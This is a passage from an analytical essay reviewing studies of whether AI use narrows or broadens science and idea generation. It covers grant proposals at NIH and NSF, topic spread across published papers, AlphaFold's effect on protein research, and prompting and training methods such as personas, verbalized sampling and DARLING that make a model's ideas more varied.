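| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about 5 percentile points lower | about 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance that a proposal won funding | no significant difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from the award so far | no significant difference | about 5% more |
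| Papers among the 5% most cited | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Higher AI involvement was also associated with lower distinctiveness among the confidential proposals at both agencies. The difference is modest, equivalent to moving a typical award from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. It does not show that either agency's awards became less varied overall, because percentile ranks average 50 every year and the year baselines remove any change that affected all proposals alike.

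The usual success rate at NIH is about 20 per cent, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by an NIH reviewer. The 4-point increase associated with AI involvement would therefore mean about a fifth more grants. But the association appeared only after the researchers added the investigator baselines. They found no significant link between AI involvement and success when they compared all NIH proposals with one another, with or without adjustments for year and field. Perhaps the heavier users were weaker applicants, whose lower success rates hid the benefit.

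The way Qian and colleagues counted proposals gives another reason for caution. In their final equation, a proposal appears once for each of its investigators and fields, so 1,783 NIH proposals with a known outcome became 5,632 observations. A proposal by four people has one outcome but counts at least four times. They allowed for repeated observations of the same person but apparently not of the same proposal under several people, which would make the estimate look more certain than it is. They got similar results when they counted each proposal in only one field.

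The contrast with NSF in funding success is also weaker than it looks. NSF's estimated $\beta$ was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.21. NIH's estimate of 0.19 lies inside that interval, so the two agencies may not differ in how they treat AI-assisted proposals. The difference in the number of papers is firmer. It remained when the researchers compared only biomedical and clinical projects at the two agencies, so the mix of subjects does not explain it.

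### More papers, but not more hits

NIH awards with more AI involvement led to more papers, but Qian and colleagues found no significant increase in highly cited ones. Because the benefits of exploration come mainly from rare successes, this might mean that AI use led to safe, forgettable research.

The data can't rule out a small increase in highly cited papers. If a typical grant had produced 0.2 such papers by this stage, an increase of 5 per cent would mean one extra paper per hundred grants, which is hard to detect. The estimate for papers in the top 5 per cent by citations was positive and the one for the top 1 per cent was slightly negative, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The awards started in 2023 or 2024, and the researchers counted citations only up to November 2025. An unusual project may need longer than that to produce its first good result.

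They suggest that language models have so far made research easier to communicate, but not easier to carry out. A model can shorten the time it takes to write a paper, but not the time it takes to grow cells. That would fit a small increase in ordinary papers.

### Different words or different projects

Language models might make abstracts look conventional merely by rewriting them in standard phrases. To test this, Qian and colleagues measured how far the 2021 abstracts and their GPT-3.5 rewrites were from the 2020 awards. The distances were nearly identical on average, even though the rewriting had changed the wording a great deal while keeping the scientific content. They concluded that the lower distinctiveness of later proposals reflects what scientists proposed as well as how they wrote.

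This is good evidence against the simplest objection, and better evidence than most of the experiments on pools of ideas provide. But GPT-3.5 was instructed to preserve each abstract's main points. A real applicant may ask a model to make a proposal more competitive, and the model may move a familiar disease into the first sentence and an unusual hypothesis into the last. The abstract would move towards the centre even though the planned experiments stayed the same. Reading the full proposals would show whether this happened.

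Other checks mostly supported the result. It hardly changed when the researchers removed promotional words or the vocabulary of AI research, or compared abstracts with two years of awards instead of one. Results were also broadly similar when they used Claude or Llama instead of GPT-3.5 to produce the rewritten text, but with Gemini the link with distinctiveness was no longer significant. Qian and colleagues think Gemini was a poor match for a period when most applicants used ChatGPT. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on correctly guessing which model people used.

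None of these checks shows that AI caused the difference, and Qian and colleagues describe their results as associations. The investigator baselines control for whatever stays the same about a person, but not for why that person used a model for one proposal and not another. The cell biologist might spend three months writing an ambitious proposal without AI and use ChatGPT for the routine continuation of an existing project. The assisted proposal would then be more conventional, more likely to win funding and quicker to produce papers, even if the model had only corrected its punctuation. This would explain the whole NIH pattern, and nothing in the data rules it out.

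### How selection could reinforce the narrowing

If language models do pull proposals towards past awards, the effect on science depends on which proposals reviewers favour. If half of all proposals are conventional, and reviewers fund 24 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the others, about 55 per cent of the awards will be conventional. If next year's applicants then use models that imitate recent awards, about 55 per cent of the new proposals will be conventional, and the reviewers' preference will raise the conventional share of awards again.

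Let $r$ be the ratio of the two success rates, here 1.2. Starting from an even split, the odds that an award is conventional after $t$ rounds are

$$r^{\,t}.$$

After five rounds, 71 per cent of awards are conventional, and after ten, 86 per cent. The share would stay at 55 per cent if applicants did not imitate past awards, and at the original half if reviewers had no preference. Real applicants copy much less faithfully, and some deliberately avoid crowded subjects, so any real drift would be slower. The example illustrates how a small preference that does limited harm by itself can have a growing effect when applicants model each round of proposals on the last round's winners.

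AI-assisted proposals were closer to recent awards at both agencies, which is some evidence of imitation. There is less evidence that reviewers preferred proposals because of this resemblance. Qian and colleagues related AI involvement to distinctiveness and to success in separate equations, and they say they did not test what connects them. NIH reviewers may have liked the assisted proposals for some other reason. Easier reading is not an obvious explanation, because abstracts with more AI involvement had longer words and sentences.

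In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculated that review may reward incremental projects that are easy to carry out and yield several papers, and that a model helps applicants write proposals that fit this pattern. Reviewers can favor such projects without preferring familiar topics. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) describe two proposals to study AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and no dataset, and the other a widely used English system with data and early results ready. A panel can reasonably call the second more feasible. If it does so every year, the first language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, which is the competency trap across a whole funding system.

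Human reviewers are supposed to judge grant proposals themselves. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars them from using language models in peer review, and NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids them to upload any part of a proposal to an unapproved AI tool. If some reviewers use language models anyway, the models may lead applicants and reviewers to the same view of what makes a good proposal.

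Individual scientists face the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser saw among story writers, and a fixed budget makes it worse. Better writing by all applicants doesn't let an agency fund more projects, so the advantage of using a model would disappear once everyone used one, but applicants who stopped using one would be at a disadvantage.

Twelve funders around the world received on average 57 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). A funder benefits from a larger pool only if it has time to judge the applications. NIH announced in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) that most review panels would continue to discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications, instead of the usual half, because of the unprecedented number. Applications in the middle third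 can still win funding, but they miss the discussion in which one enthusiastic reviewer might persuade the others.

### What NIH's rule changes

In July 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would not consider an application the applicant's original idea if AI had substantially developed it or any section of it. Applicants could still use AI for limited aspects of an application. The agency also limited each lead scientist to six applications a year, after evidence that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in one round. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can withhold money, end the grant or refer the case for a misconduct investigation. Both rules took effect with applications due on September 25, 2025, too late to affect more than a few of the proposals that Qian and colleagues studied.

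NSF has been more permissive. It encourages but does not require applicants to disclose their use of generative AI, and it holds them responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* explains that, for awards made since December 8, 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct also covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools.

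NIH's rule should discourage the most extreme use, having a model write whole applications, but it may do little about the use that Qian and colleagues observed. The notice gives no threshold for "substantially", and a scientist who lets a model redraft one sentence in eight could reasonably call that limited help. Universities have to rely largely on scientists' own judgements. Under the University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, for example, lead scientists certify that AI did not substantially develop any section.

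The rule also concerns who had an idea, not whether the idea is unusual. A scientist can still write a conventional proposal without help, while one who found an unfamiliar hypothesis with a model's help may now hesitate to submit it. The limit of six applications affects few people, according to NIH, and has not stopped the total from growing. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round and expected substantially more for January 2027.

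NIH's success rate fell to about 13 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to DrugMonkey, largely because the agency began paying for several years of a project at once. A proposal used to be almost certain of funding if reviewers ranked it in about the top 9 per cent, and now it has to be in the top 4. It is unknown whether AI-assisted proposals still have an advantage under these conditions. It will also be harder to find out, because applicants who could lose a grant for using words typical of AI-generated text have good reason to delete them.

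## The choice of topics in science

Scientists often take up a new subject without applying for a grant, but most of what they work on eventually appears in their papers. Published papers are therefore the broadest record of whether scientists explore less when they use AI. They can show how many subjects each scientist works on and how many all scientists cover together, and one number can rise while the other falls.

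Suppose four biologists each study one topic (A, B, C or D) and write four papers a year. A new tool makes work on A and B much easier because those topics have plenty of data, so each biologist writes two papers on A and two on B. Suppose instead that the tool opens up four unstudied topics (E to H), and each biologist writes two papers on their old topic and two on a new one.

| | Topics per biologist | Topics covered together | Chance that two random papers differ in topic |
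|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| Tool that helps with A and B | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Tool that opens up E to H | 2 | 8 | 87.5% |

With either tool, every biologist enters at least one new topic and covers twice as many as before, but one tool halves the range of topics the field covers and the other doubles it. Someone who looked only at individual careers could not see this difference.

### Papers that use AI cover less ground

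*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics because it is about scientists who apply AI, not those who develop it. To find the papers that used AI, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

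The classifier identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of them would probably have been more productive without AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

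To compare how much ground the papers covered, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field. An embedding model converted the title and abstract of each paper into a vector $p_i$ of 768 numbers. They then calculated the centre $c$ of each sample and its *knowledge extent*, which is the distance from the centre to the most remote paper:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{KE} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert.$$

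Over 1,000 repeated draws, the median knowledge extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63 per cent is a difference in distance, so it does not mean that scientists have abandoned one topic in twenty. Knowledge extent also depends heavily on the single paper farthest from the centre. Five papers at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line have their centre at 4 and an extent of 4. Four papers at position 4 and one at position 9 have their centre at 5 and the same extent, although they are much more concentrated. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which is higher when papers are spread evenly across the space, and found that it was lower for AI papers too.

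One study found that scientists used AI more on topics with more available data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. This fits March's account of why organisations neglect exploration. A scientist with a million labelled scans can train a model and soon show that it beats the previous one, while a scientist who studies how a rare phenomenon began may have almost nothing to train a model on.

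The evidence that AI itself narrows the work is weaker. Hao and colleagues used titles and abstracts both to identify AI papers and to measure the distances between them. Papers that mention neural networks share vocabulary, so an embedding model would probably place them closer together even if their subjects differ. Any thousand papers that share a method might cover a narrower range than a random thousand. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the difference is specific to AI.

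The comparison is also between AI papers and other papers, not between science with AI and science without it. Because 0.75 per cent of papers use AI, fewer than one in 10,000 random pairs consists of two AI papers, so even if all AI papers were identical, the average distance between papers would hardly change. But the effect could grow, because the share of papers that use AI rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025.

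Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI-assisted study cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same study done without AI. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on one another's results. But an AI-assisted study and the papers citing it together covered slightly more ground, by 3.46 per cent, than a study done without AI and the papers citing it. Both results would appear if a useful method were spreading among scientists in separate fields.

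This research provides little direct evidence about generative models. The most common methods were older ones, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers published since 2023 but call that analysis preliminary. Their explanation may not apply to language models, because a scientist needs a large dataset to train an image classifier but not to ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar field.

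### More scientists are entering new fields

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them biomedical, and assigned each of their papers to one of 26 fields. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of the scientists published in a field that was new to them, compared with 30.4 per cent in 2022. If the trend from 2011 to 2022 had continued, the share would have been about 29 per cent. The average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

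Established scientists changed direction the most. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the references in each paper were from those the scientist had cited in the previous three years, on a scale from 0 to 1. For established scientists, the distance rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025. It barely changed for junior scientists, which Zheng and colleagues suggest is because they need a recognisable speciality to win jobs and grants. The distance also rose more in poorer countries where English is not widely used, mostly because of scientists in China. Language models may have made it easier for them to read and write about unfamiliar subjects in English.

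To link these changes to language models, Zheng and colleagues estimated the share of AI-written sentences in each paper from its vocabulary, much as Qian and colleagues did for grant abstracts. They compared 244,062 scientists whose recent papers averaged more than 15 per cent with 211,911 whose papers averaged less than 5 per cent, after matching them by career stage, field, type of country and recent output. The heavy users were already exploring more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap widened after 2022. Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that scientists who explored more were more likely to take up language models, which may then have led them to explore even more.

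The widening gap does not show that the models had this effect. A cell biologist who moves into engineering may use a chatbot to help write for unfamiliar readers, so exploration could lead to AI writing as easily as the reverse. Engineering researchers also write with AI more than most scientists do, and a biologist who starts to publish with them may pick up their habits. Remote collaboration since the pandemic and changes in funding could also have encouraged scientists to change fields.

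Zheng and colleagues' sample might also inflate the rise. They included only scientists with at least three papers in a biomedical archive between 2023 and 2025, which favours people who were productive in those years and so had more chances to enter a new field. The rise remained when they compared scientists with themselves and adjusted for the number of papers, so the sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

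Scientists who use language models also seem to read more widely. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After the first sign that a scientist had used a language model, that scientist became 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books than comparable scientists who had not, and cited works that were on average 0.379 years younger and slightly less cited. Microsoft's addition of a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 allowed a cleaner test. Bing users then opened books in the preprint archive arXiv at a rate 26.3 per cent higher than expected from the behaviour of visitors from Google. These measures cover the age, format and fame of what scientists read but not its subject, so the results could look the same if many scientists had started to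 cite the same obscure book.

Qian and colleagues found no such broadening in grant proposals. Perhaps scientists are willing to try an unfamiliar field in a paper but not in a grant application, which reviewers judge partly on the applicant's record.

### Science as a whole

Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields became less concentrated across more than 3,000 topics after 2022, and that scientists who published outside their own field spread themselves more evenly among the others. If the scientists who entered new fields had all moved to the same few places, their collective range could still have shrunk. In the example of the four biologists, these findings look more like the effect of the tool that opened up new topics than of the one that drew everyone to A and B.

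Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for narrowing in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They compared random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year by the scientific terms they used, on a scale where 0 means identical use and 1 means no terms in common. In physics and mathematics, the average score hardly changed. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, but they had been doing so since 2015, as the field concentrated on deep learning, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021.

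Standard text about licences, data and author roles accounts for much of the apparent sharp convergence among health and life science papers after 2022, just as language models arrived. Journals increasingly require such text. Most of the convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these standard phrases.

Bekkerman and colleagues' measure is always close to 1 because two random papers have little in common, and this makes small losses hard to see. Suppose a discipline has 100 equally popular topics, and two papers score 0.9 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. The average is 0.999. If scientists abandoned half the topics, the average would fall only to 0.998. The study compared enough pairs to detect a change of that size, so its results count against a large loss of topics, but the effect of losing five topics would be too small to detect.

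### What AlphaFold made cheaper

Scientists may also explore more because AI makes some unexplored topics cheaper to study. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use the shape to work out what the protein does. Determining a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind published 365,000 predicted shapes for anyone to use in July 2021, and had published more than 200 million a year later.

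Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release as a natural experiment. Of about 570,000 proteins in an expert-curated database, only 8 per cent already had a shape determined in the laboratory. Predictions added much less to what biologists knew about these proteins than about the rest. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed, leaving out papers that only reported a shape. Research on both had grown at similar rates before the release. Afterwards, research on the proteins without a known shape rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, depending on the method of counting papers, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

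A predicted protein shape can lead to new research. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The laboratory suspected from this prediction that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins joined together to recognise Bouncer, and tested the idea in experiments.

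Other evidence also suggests that AlphaFold caused the shift. By 2024, papers about proteins without a known shape cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often than papers about proteins with one. Hill and Stein also compared proteins that AlphaFold had covered with similar ones that were too short for it to cover. Research on the covered proteins grew much faster, though that estimate is very imprecise.

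The percentages describe relative growth, so they do not separate new work from work diverted from familiar proteins. The growth also started from a low base. Before the release, the average protein with a known shape had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average protein without one. If the ratio were ten to one, a 40 per cent rise would reduce it to about seven to one.

Structural biologists, who determine the shapes, kept publishing new ones at the same rate, and many used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined which proteins these biologists chose. The share from families nobody had worked on had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after 2021, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change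 was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins for which its predictions were confident.

Drug research has not followed so far. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in developing a drug, and found no significant shift towards proteins without a known shape. The estimate is noisy, because only about 1 per cent of the proteins had any such test, and companies keep many results private. But there is good reason to expect a delay, because researchers rarely look for a drug that acts on a protein until experiments in cells and animals have linked it to a disease, and AlphaFold does not make those experiments cheaper. The extra basic research may eventually establish more of these links.

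### Where a tool lowers the cost

Sun and colleagues offer a model that can reconcile the AlphaFold results with those of Hao and colleagues. A scientist chooses one project and wants the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of succeeding, minus the cost. Projects differ in their distance $z$ from what the field already knows. If AI changes the chance of success from $h_{pre}(z)$ to $h_{post}(z)$, its contribution at that distance is

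$$r(z) = \frac{h_{post}(z)}{h_{pre}(z)}.$$

Sun and colleagues call AI *data-reinforcing* when $r$ falls with distance, so it helps most with familiar projects, and *frontier-expanding* when $r$ rises with distance.

Suppose that success with a familiar protein is worth 10, success with an unfamiliar one is worth 20, and each project costs 2.

| | Familiar: chance of success | Familiar: payoff | Unfamiliar: chance of success | Unfamiliar: payoff |
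|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 4.0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Data-reinforcing AI | 90% | 7.0 | 22% | 2.4 |
| Frontier-expanding AI | 66% | 4.6 | 50% | 8.0 |

Both kinds of AI improve both projects, but the scientist switches to the unfamiliar protein only with the frontier-expanding kind. The help also has to be large enough to close the original gap between the two payoffs, as with the office's old and new routines. If AI raised the chance of success with the unfamiliar protein only to 25 per cent, $r$ would still rise with distance, but the payoff would be 3, below the 4.6 for the familiar one.

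A classifier trained on a scientist's own data is probably data-reinforcing, since it works best where data are plentiful. AlphaFold is closer to frontier-expanding, because it learned patterns from known proteins that also hold for many unfamiliar ones. A language model may be somewhere in between, because it probably helps most with well-documented subjects, even if they are new to the user. Individual scientists could then work on a wider range of topics, as Zheng and colleagues observed, without the field taking up any new questions.

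### Time saved and the papers that get finished

AI can also change which projects scientists finish once they have started them. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model this on the assumption that language models save time, cost nothing and make no additional mistakes. A researcher spends a period $s$ finding out how valuable a project is, and then either abandons it or develops it. Development includes the work that any publication requires, such as figures and formatting, and optional work, such as follow-up experiments. The researcher wants the highest long-run value per unit of time:

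$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average value published per project started}}{s + \text{average development time per project started}}.$$

A simplified version with invented numbers, leaving out the optional work, shows how it matters where AI saves time. Suppose a third of projects are worth 10, a third 5 and a third 2. It takes four weeks to find out which kind a project is and six weeks to write it up. A researcher who starts one project of each kind and publishes only the best gains 10 in 18 weeks, or 0.56 a week. The table shows the value per week for each policy.

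| | Publish only the best | Publish the best two | Publish all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.56 | **0.63** | 0.57 |
| AI cuts finding out to one week | **1.11** | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| AI cuts writing up to one week | 0.77 | 1.07 | **1.13** |

Researchers become more selective when AI speeds up discovery, because starting again takes less time, but less selective when it speeds up writing, because even a weak result now justifies a week's work. Duede and colleagues prove that, in the full model, both kinds of saving also lead researchers to develop each paper less thoroughly. In the example, a researcher's time without AI is worth 0.63 a week, so it is worth spending a week on extra checks that add 0.8 to a paper's value. When AI speeds up the writing, time is worth 1.13 a week, and the researcher does better to start something else. Papers become more thorough only if AI speeds up optional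 work such as the extra checks.

So far, language models have probably saved scientists the most time in writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after scientists began using them, they posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints than similar scientists who did not, depending on the archive. The model would predict such an increase, with more marginal results among the additional papers. It would also predict that a field that uses AI mainly to find promising projects will publish a smaller share of what it starts.

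The model does not include topics, so it does not predict whether the abandoned projects would be the unusual ones. Its researchers learn exactly what a project is worth before they decide whether to drop it, whereas real scientists have to guess. If AI makes it easier to start again, scientists may drop an unfamiliar line of work after its first disappointing result, and fall into Levinthal and March's failure trap while trying more ideas than ever.

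## Tested ways to keep the options varied

The narrowing in these cases could come from the models or from the way people use them. An institution can change how it uses a model, but it can do little about the model itself except choose another. Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the model the same and changing only the prompts.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for products that college students would buy for less than $50. They measured the average embedding distance between the ideas and used ideas from students in a product design course for comparison.

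| How the researchers got the ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One idea from each of many separate sessions | 0.452 |
| A finished list, with each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| Lists of 100, no special instructions | 0.679 |
| Lists written with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Short drafts first, then revisions to make them differ | 0.698 |
| Lists with a random design constraint, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
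| New solutions to problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| Lists written from the viewpoint of random personas | 0.757 |
| Students' own ideas | 0.773 |

The same model produced both the 0.452 and the 0.757, so much of the narrowing depends on how the model is used. The worst result came from separate sessions, which is how office staff usually work with a model.

Asking for boldness backfired because many of the bolder products converged on the same features, particularly scents. The sonnets hardly helped, probably because they had nothing to do with products. Personas and design constraints gave each session a different starting point. More eccentric personas, including Martians, did not steadily add variety. They moved the ideas further from the students', but the ideas still formed clusters.

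### Ordinary people as personas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) explain in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* why giving a model a persona helps vary its ideas. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start looking for ideas in different places. Every session with a model starts from the same mixture of everyone's knowledge unless a persona changes that starting point.

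Deng and colleagues tested this with fitness products. In one experiment, 99 people recruited online and 99 sessions with GPT-4o each produced ten ideas. The researchers sorted each idea by field, psychological need and product form, which allows 810 combinations, and counted how many combinations each group covered. They chose this method because they distrusted embedding distance, which gave a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope a higher similarity score than two near-identical suggestions to eat fruit.

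People covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o without a persona covered 89. Personas based on famous fitness entrepreneurs raised the model's total to 164. Randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as people. The entrepreneur personas probably work less well because texts often mention famous entrepreneurs together.

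An ordinary persona also reduces variety within a session. Each new idea added an average of 0.88 new categories with such a persona and 1.02 without one, because the persona's ideas kept returning to the same concerns. Deng and colleagues corrected this with a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which makes a model work through several steps before it answers. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then described the products.

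In the second experiment, with 83 sessions or people in each group, this prompt alone raised the model's total from 85 combinations to 152. Adding ordinary personas raised it to 240, compared with 196 for people. The same steps did not increase people's total, which was 184 when they had to revise their own lists. Telling staff to go back and make their ideas more different is therefore unlikely to help much.

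GPT-4o both wrote the AI ideas and did all the sorting into categories, but the methods ranked the same when Gemini did the sorting and when newer models wrote the ideas. These methods mattered more for the newer models, whose default ideas were less varied. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions with GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompts can still draw out the wider range of ideas that the newer models are able to produce.

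Personas do not always make the options more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's entries in the circular economy contest that Boussioux and colleagues had studied. In all four comparisons, entries written with random personas were more alike than those written without. For one set of solutions, the average similarity was 0.62 with personas and 0.56 without. An office should therefore test personas on its own questions by counting the separate schemes in a list written with them and a list written without.

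### Drafts, odds and temperature

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024), an older study that provides part of the case for chain-of-thought prompts, tried 35 prompts on the same task of inventing products for students. The average similarity of the ideas was 0.377 with a plain prompt, 0.255 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.243 when students came up with them. Offering the model a tip or threatening to turn it off made almost no difference. Including a *Harvard Business Review* article on better brainstorming in the prompt made the ideas slightly more alike.

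The chain-of-thought figure came from a newer version of GPT-4 than the figure for the plain prompt, so part of the gain may be due to the model. In the 2026 comparison, a later version reached a similarity of 0.244 without a special prompt, while chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-4o only a little. When Meincke and colleagues used the same model for both prompts, the chain-of-thought ideas were more varied until each session had produced about 750 ideas. In about 15 per cent of the runs, the model rated its drafts bold enough and skipped the revision, and the researchers removed those runs. An office using such a prompt would need to check that the model had followed it.

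Another method, *verbalized sampling*, has the model give several answers with a probability for each, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the steps. Suppose an official asks for five ways to cut traffic, and the model gives retimed signals a probability of 50 per cent and night deliveries 5 per cent. If a hundred departments each drew from this same list, about five would get night deliveries, whereas a plain question might have given all of them retimed signals.

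The software has to make the draw because models are bad at it, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports. In one corrective prompt, the researchers told a model that it had picked the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs. Drawing from a list adds no variety beyond what the list contains, and the stated probabilities are the model's guesses. But a list includes ideas that a single answer leaves out, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors for time.

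Raising the temperature helps less. GPT-4o's average distance rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1. Terwiesch and colleagues found that its output often became nonsense above 1, so an office that already uses the usual setting has little room to raise it. Deng and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not close the gap with people.

### What the variety costs

None of the three comparisons of prompts measured whether the more varied ideas were as good as the less varied ones. Meincke and colleagues point out that variety is easy to get by giving up quality, for example by suggesting a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and clever. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two broad evaluations in which prompts that increased variety often reduced quality.

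Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers about the students' ideas and GPT-4's original ones. The model's ideas were seven times as likely to be among the 10% that customers most wanted to buy. Customers wanted a student's idea less the further it was from the model's nearest idea. This suggests that pushing a model into the regions that only students had explored would lower the average appeal of its ideas. However, students and the model produced the same number of ideas above the median for both appeal and novelty. An institution looking for ideas that are both good and unfamiliar would therefore have gained as much from the students as from the model, although more of the students' other ideas were poor.

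### Several models and bigger pools

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be foolish not to try five models and mix the results. Terwiesch and colleagues tested a mixture of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. A hundred ideas, 25 from each model, had an average distance of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773.

The researchers call the mixture's result extremely good, but GPT-4 Turbo alone had reached 0.756. About a quarter of all pairs of ideas in the mixture came from the same model. The published scores imply that two ideas from one model were on average 0.74 apart and two from different models 0.77, so mixing added little variety. It is more useful as protection against choosing a model that produces similar ideas, because the models' scores differed a great deal and a model's age was a poor guide to its score. OpenAI's o3-mini,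 one of the newest in the comparison, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Since a model's ideas cost almost nothing, an office could also ask for many more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000 and measured the distance from each student's idea to its closest match. The average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at 1,000 ideas. But Meincke and colleagues had counted two ideas as the same only when the distance was 0.2 or less, so the typical student idea still had no real counterpart among the thousand. Someone would also have to judge the larger pool, which would cost $24,000 for a thousand ideas at the $24 per solution that evaluation cost in Boussioux and colleagues' experiment.

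### Training that rewards variety

Prompts work around a preference that training gave the model. Li and colleagues instead changed the training, using a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning). In the usual version of this training, the model writes several answers to a question, another model scores their quality, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. DARLING multiplies each quality score by a measure of how different the answer is from the rest.

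To measure difference, a classifier trained on human judgements decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Let $d(y_i, y_j)$ be 1 if answers $i$ and $j$ differ in meaning and 0 if they do not. With $n$ answers, the reward for answer $y_i$ is

$$r(y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j),$$

where $r$ is the quality score. (Li and colleagues also scale the second factor to lie between 0 and 1.)

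Suppose a model writes eight answers about city traffic. Six recommend retimed signals and score 0.8 each, one recommends a congestion charge and scores 0.7, and one is nonsense and scores 0.1. The average is 0.7, so ordinary training makes the signals answer more likely and doesn't change the likelihood of the charge. Under DARLING, each signals answer differs from only two of the other seven, which cuts its reward to 0.23. The charge and the nonsense differ from every other answer, so they keep their scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The average is now 0.27, so training makes the charge more likely and both the signals and the nonsense less likely. If the charge later became the common answer, its advantage would shrink too.

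Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 questions from real users. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to a reference answer, and variety by how many answers to the same question differed in meaning.

| | Preferred by the judge | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Trained for quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
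| Trained with DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
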